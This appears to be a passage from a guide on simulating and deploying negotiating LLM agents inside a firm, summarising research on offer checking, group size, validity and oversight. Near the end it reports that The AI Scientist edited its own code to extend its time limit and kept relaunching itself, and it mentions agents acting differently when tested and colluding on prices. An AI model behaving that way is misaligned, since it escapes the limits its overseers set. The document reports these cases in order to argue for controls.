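A program can check some offers before they reach the other agent. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, designed such a program for two widely used standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks and messages. Neither standard checks whether a negotiation produces a good result.

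In Albayaydh and Zhao's design, every offer follows a fixed format with fields for the round, the deadline and the proposed division. The program returns any offer that breaks a rule, for example by giving away more than 100% of something. It lets through valid but odd offers, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous one, but flags them for review. In the computing example, it could block an offer to lend hours that a department has already used.

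They tested this design on a bargaining problem with a known best answer. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400, the maximum. If they split both goods evenly, their combined value is 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the results for two models made by Meta, with 30 trials in each row. The last two columns cover only the trials that ended in agreement.

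| Model | Type of message | Agreements | Average share of maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

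The averages for Llama 3.1 are close to what an even split would achieve, so the agents missed most of the possible gain from trading. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that checking made results more consistent in both models. The evidence is good for Llama 3.1, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest of three bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item was worth 90 to one bidder, and 65 and 40 to the others. In theory, no bidder can do better than by bidding its true value. With both models, the bidder who valued the item most won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao consider this their most striking result, because a record of who won would not show the difference. However, if the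 other bidders bid their true values, any bid above 65 wins at the same price, so these errors cost nothing. But a bid of 75 would lose the item to a rival who valued it at 80 and bid that amount.

In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs. They reached agreement in one of 24 attempts, and the researchers ran out of computing quota before finishing the task. The design is promising, but it has had only a small first test. The researchers never paired different models, used only invented tasks and did not measure how much the checks slowed the agents down. The program also cannot detect manipulation in ordinary language that breaks no formal rule.

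A firm should read a sample of the negotiations its software marks as failures before attributing them to the agents. In the test, the researchers' software counted three of the 30 free-text negotiations with Llama 3.1 as failures, but the transcripts showed that two had ended in agreement. The agents had not written "ACCEPT" in the expected way. An earlier version of the software had put the success rate at 70%.

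### Testing with more agents

If the two departments' agents do well, the firm might extend lending to all of its departments. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, show why a test with two agents may not predict how a larger group will behave. In their coordination game, agents are paired at random and each chooses one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and never sees the whole group.

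The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 11 pairs of words. Calling a language model for every choice in large groups would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then had a program draw choices from those probabilities. The program's results closely matched those of smaller groups that used the models directly.

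For the pair "White" and "African", single GPT-4o agents had no clear preference. Groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100, and almost always with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so a slight tendency in how the agents respond to their memories decides it instead.

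The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Larger groups could also reverse the agents' individual preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing only groups of up to five would have missed this reversal. In Quadir's announcement of the study for the university, senior author Andrea Baronchelli therefore recommends testing a range of group sizes.

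Agents in this game have no reason to defect, because their shared goal is always to match. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and any agent could meet any other. The results therefore do not show that larger groups defect more or bargain worse. Flint and colleagues argue only that researchers can no longer assume, without testing, that group size has little effect on collusion, deception or cooperation.

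In the computing example, adding agents could also reduce lending by spreading the loss from a defection across more departments. Suppose 20 departments put their spare hours into a common pool. An agent that keeps back 20 hours still gains $40, but the $200 loss is now spread over 19 others, at about $10.50 each. No single agent then has much reason to respond, whereas with only two departments the victim would notice and could stop lending. The firm could run the simulation with 2, 5, 10 and 20 agents to see whether lending declines.

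### When to ask a person

Some disputes will need a manager, and the simulations can help the firm decide when to refer them. Suppose a referral costs $50 of a manager's time, and the manager answers the same morning and makes the right decision. In the simulations, 90% of disputes still open after the first round end in the second, and the rest never end.

Letting the agents continue after the first round costs $32 if they settle in the second and $160 if they never settle. The expected cost is 0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 160, or about $45, so they should continue. If only 40% of the disputes left after the second round end in the third, and never settling would cost a further $128, the expected cost of continuing is 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 128, or about $90. The firm should therefore call in the manager after two failed rounds.

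The firm should refer some events to a person, however little money is involved. These might include any attempt by one agent to change the other's jobs, any deal that takes hours from a third department, and a second broken promise within a month. No experiment has shown that these are the right triggers, but all three suggest that the problem goes beyond one week's hours.

Agents can also use referrals to the manager as a bargaining tactic. If the manager always splits the disputed hours evenly, an agent gains by exaggerating its needs and refusing to settle. The manager can reduce this incentive by basing decisions on the job log, and the firm can check whether one agent does consistently better when disputes go to the manager.

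### The trial and daily use

After the simulations, the firm could run the agents in an isolated copy of the real scheduling software, and then begin a small trial. It might limit each loan to 5 hours and have a manager approve every one. Reid and colleagues warn that such close supervision can hide problems that would appear later, so the firm could keep the limit but drop the approvals halfway through the trial.

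A short trial provides little evidence about rare failures. Each agent is the lender in about a quarter of weeks, so an eight-week trial would give it about two chances to lend. An agent that breaks half its promises would still have a 25% chance of keeping its promise both times. The trial is better at revealing practical faults, such as a job log that mislabels urgent work.

In daily use, the firm cannot rely on the agents' good intentions. Reid and colleagues advise controlling what agents can do instead of perfecting how they reason. They cite The AI Scientist, an automated research system. When its experiments ran too long, it sometimes tried to extend the time limit by editing its own code. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until someone stepped in. In the computing example, the scheduler should enforce each department's hours, and neither agent should have permission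 to change the scheduler.

The firm also needs records that show who was responsible. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to a named person and logging its actions and messages under its own identity. They also recommend saving earlier states so that the firm can undo a mistake. Here, the log would show each promise, each loan and what the borrowed hours were for. The firm could then track the same four measures it used in the simulation.

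The firm should repeat the simulation whenever it changes an agent's model. Albayaydh and Zhao note that an upgrade could change how an agent bargains without causing any visible error. For example, if the fraud agent's new model refuses loans more often, the computers will stay just as busy but spend more time on reruns and less on urgent work.

### Whether simulated behaviour carries over to work

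A firm could follow this whole procedure and still learn little about how its agents behave at work. Reid and colleagues treat this as a question of validity, meaning whether a test supports the conclusions people draw from it. They ask, for instance, whether an agent that is greedy in a prisoner's dilemma will also be greedy in a complex negotiation over resources. It may not be, because models in earlier experiments defected far more often when they saw only the payoffs than when they read the same game as a story.

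A test can also cover too few situations, so that the agents never face a week in which both departments have an emergency. It can measure the wrong thing, as when the agreement rate is high because one agent gives in to everything. Reid and colleagues also want firms to consider what happens if they rely on a test that is wrong. In the computing example, some jobs would run late, but in a hospital the same mistake could harm patients.

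Research that uses language models in place of people gives further reasons for caution. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), nine models matched the overall cooperation of human players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but the simulated players varied less than people did and responded differently to their partners' moves. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of simulated business operations, reports that models did better when they could respond directly to information about payoffs than when they had to interpret other agents' signals. It recommends checking each role separately, because a simulation can get the total right even when the behaviour behind it is wrong.

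A firm could apply this advice by checking whether the less busy agent reports its spare hours, whether the busier agent interprets the offer correctly, and whether the hours then go to urgent work. If the total gain looks right but the less busy agent is lending hours it needs, the result may not last.

The objection is weaker for a firm testing its own agents than for a researcher studying people, because the firm can simulate with the same models, prompts and tools that it will use at work. Only the surroundings and some of the partners are artificial, though these can still matter a great deal. Real job lists are messier than simulated ones, and agents at work will deal with each other for longer. They may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of conflict between simulated players, recommends using such experiments to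 test theories and suggest hypotheses, alongside other kinds of evidence. A firm could likewise use its simulation to find problems worth fixing, without treating the failure rate as a forecast.

The support for the individual checks varies:

| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| Vary the partner | In the fishing game, fewer groups lasted a year when a greedy newcomer joined |
| Test each model in both roles | In wholesale bargaining, Qwen3-Max was a strong buyer but a weak seller |
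| Test with and without messages | Discussion reduced overuse of shared resources, but a private channel helped sellers fix prices |
| Vary the number of agents | Flint and colleagues found large effects in a game without defection |
| Use fixed formats and check offers | Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small models on invented tasks |
| Test in four stages, apply a safety factor, set triggers for referral | Judgement |

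Even for the best-supported checks, the evidence shows only that the factor they test changes how agents behave. No experiment has compared firms that run these tests with firms that do not. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little data on real failures of agent systems. Without such data, nobody can say how well a simulation score predicts losses at work.

A firm can collect some of this evidence itself by writing down what it expects before each stage. Suppose it expects, based on the simulation, that the agents will achieve 85% of the possible surplus, but they achieve only 60% in the isolated copy of the real system, running on job lists from the same months. The firm should then find the cause before it starts the trial, even if 60% would justify using the agents.
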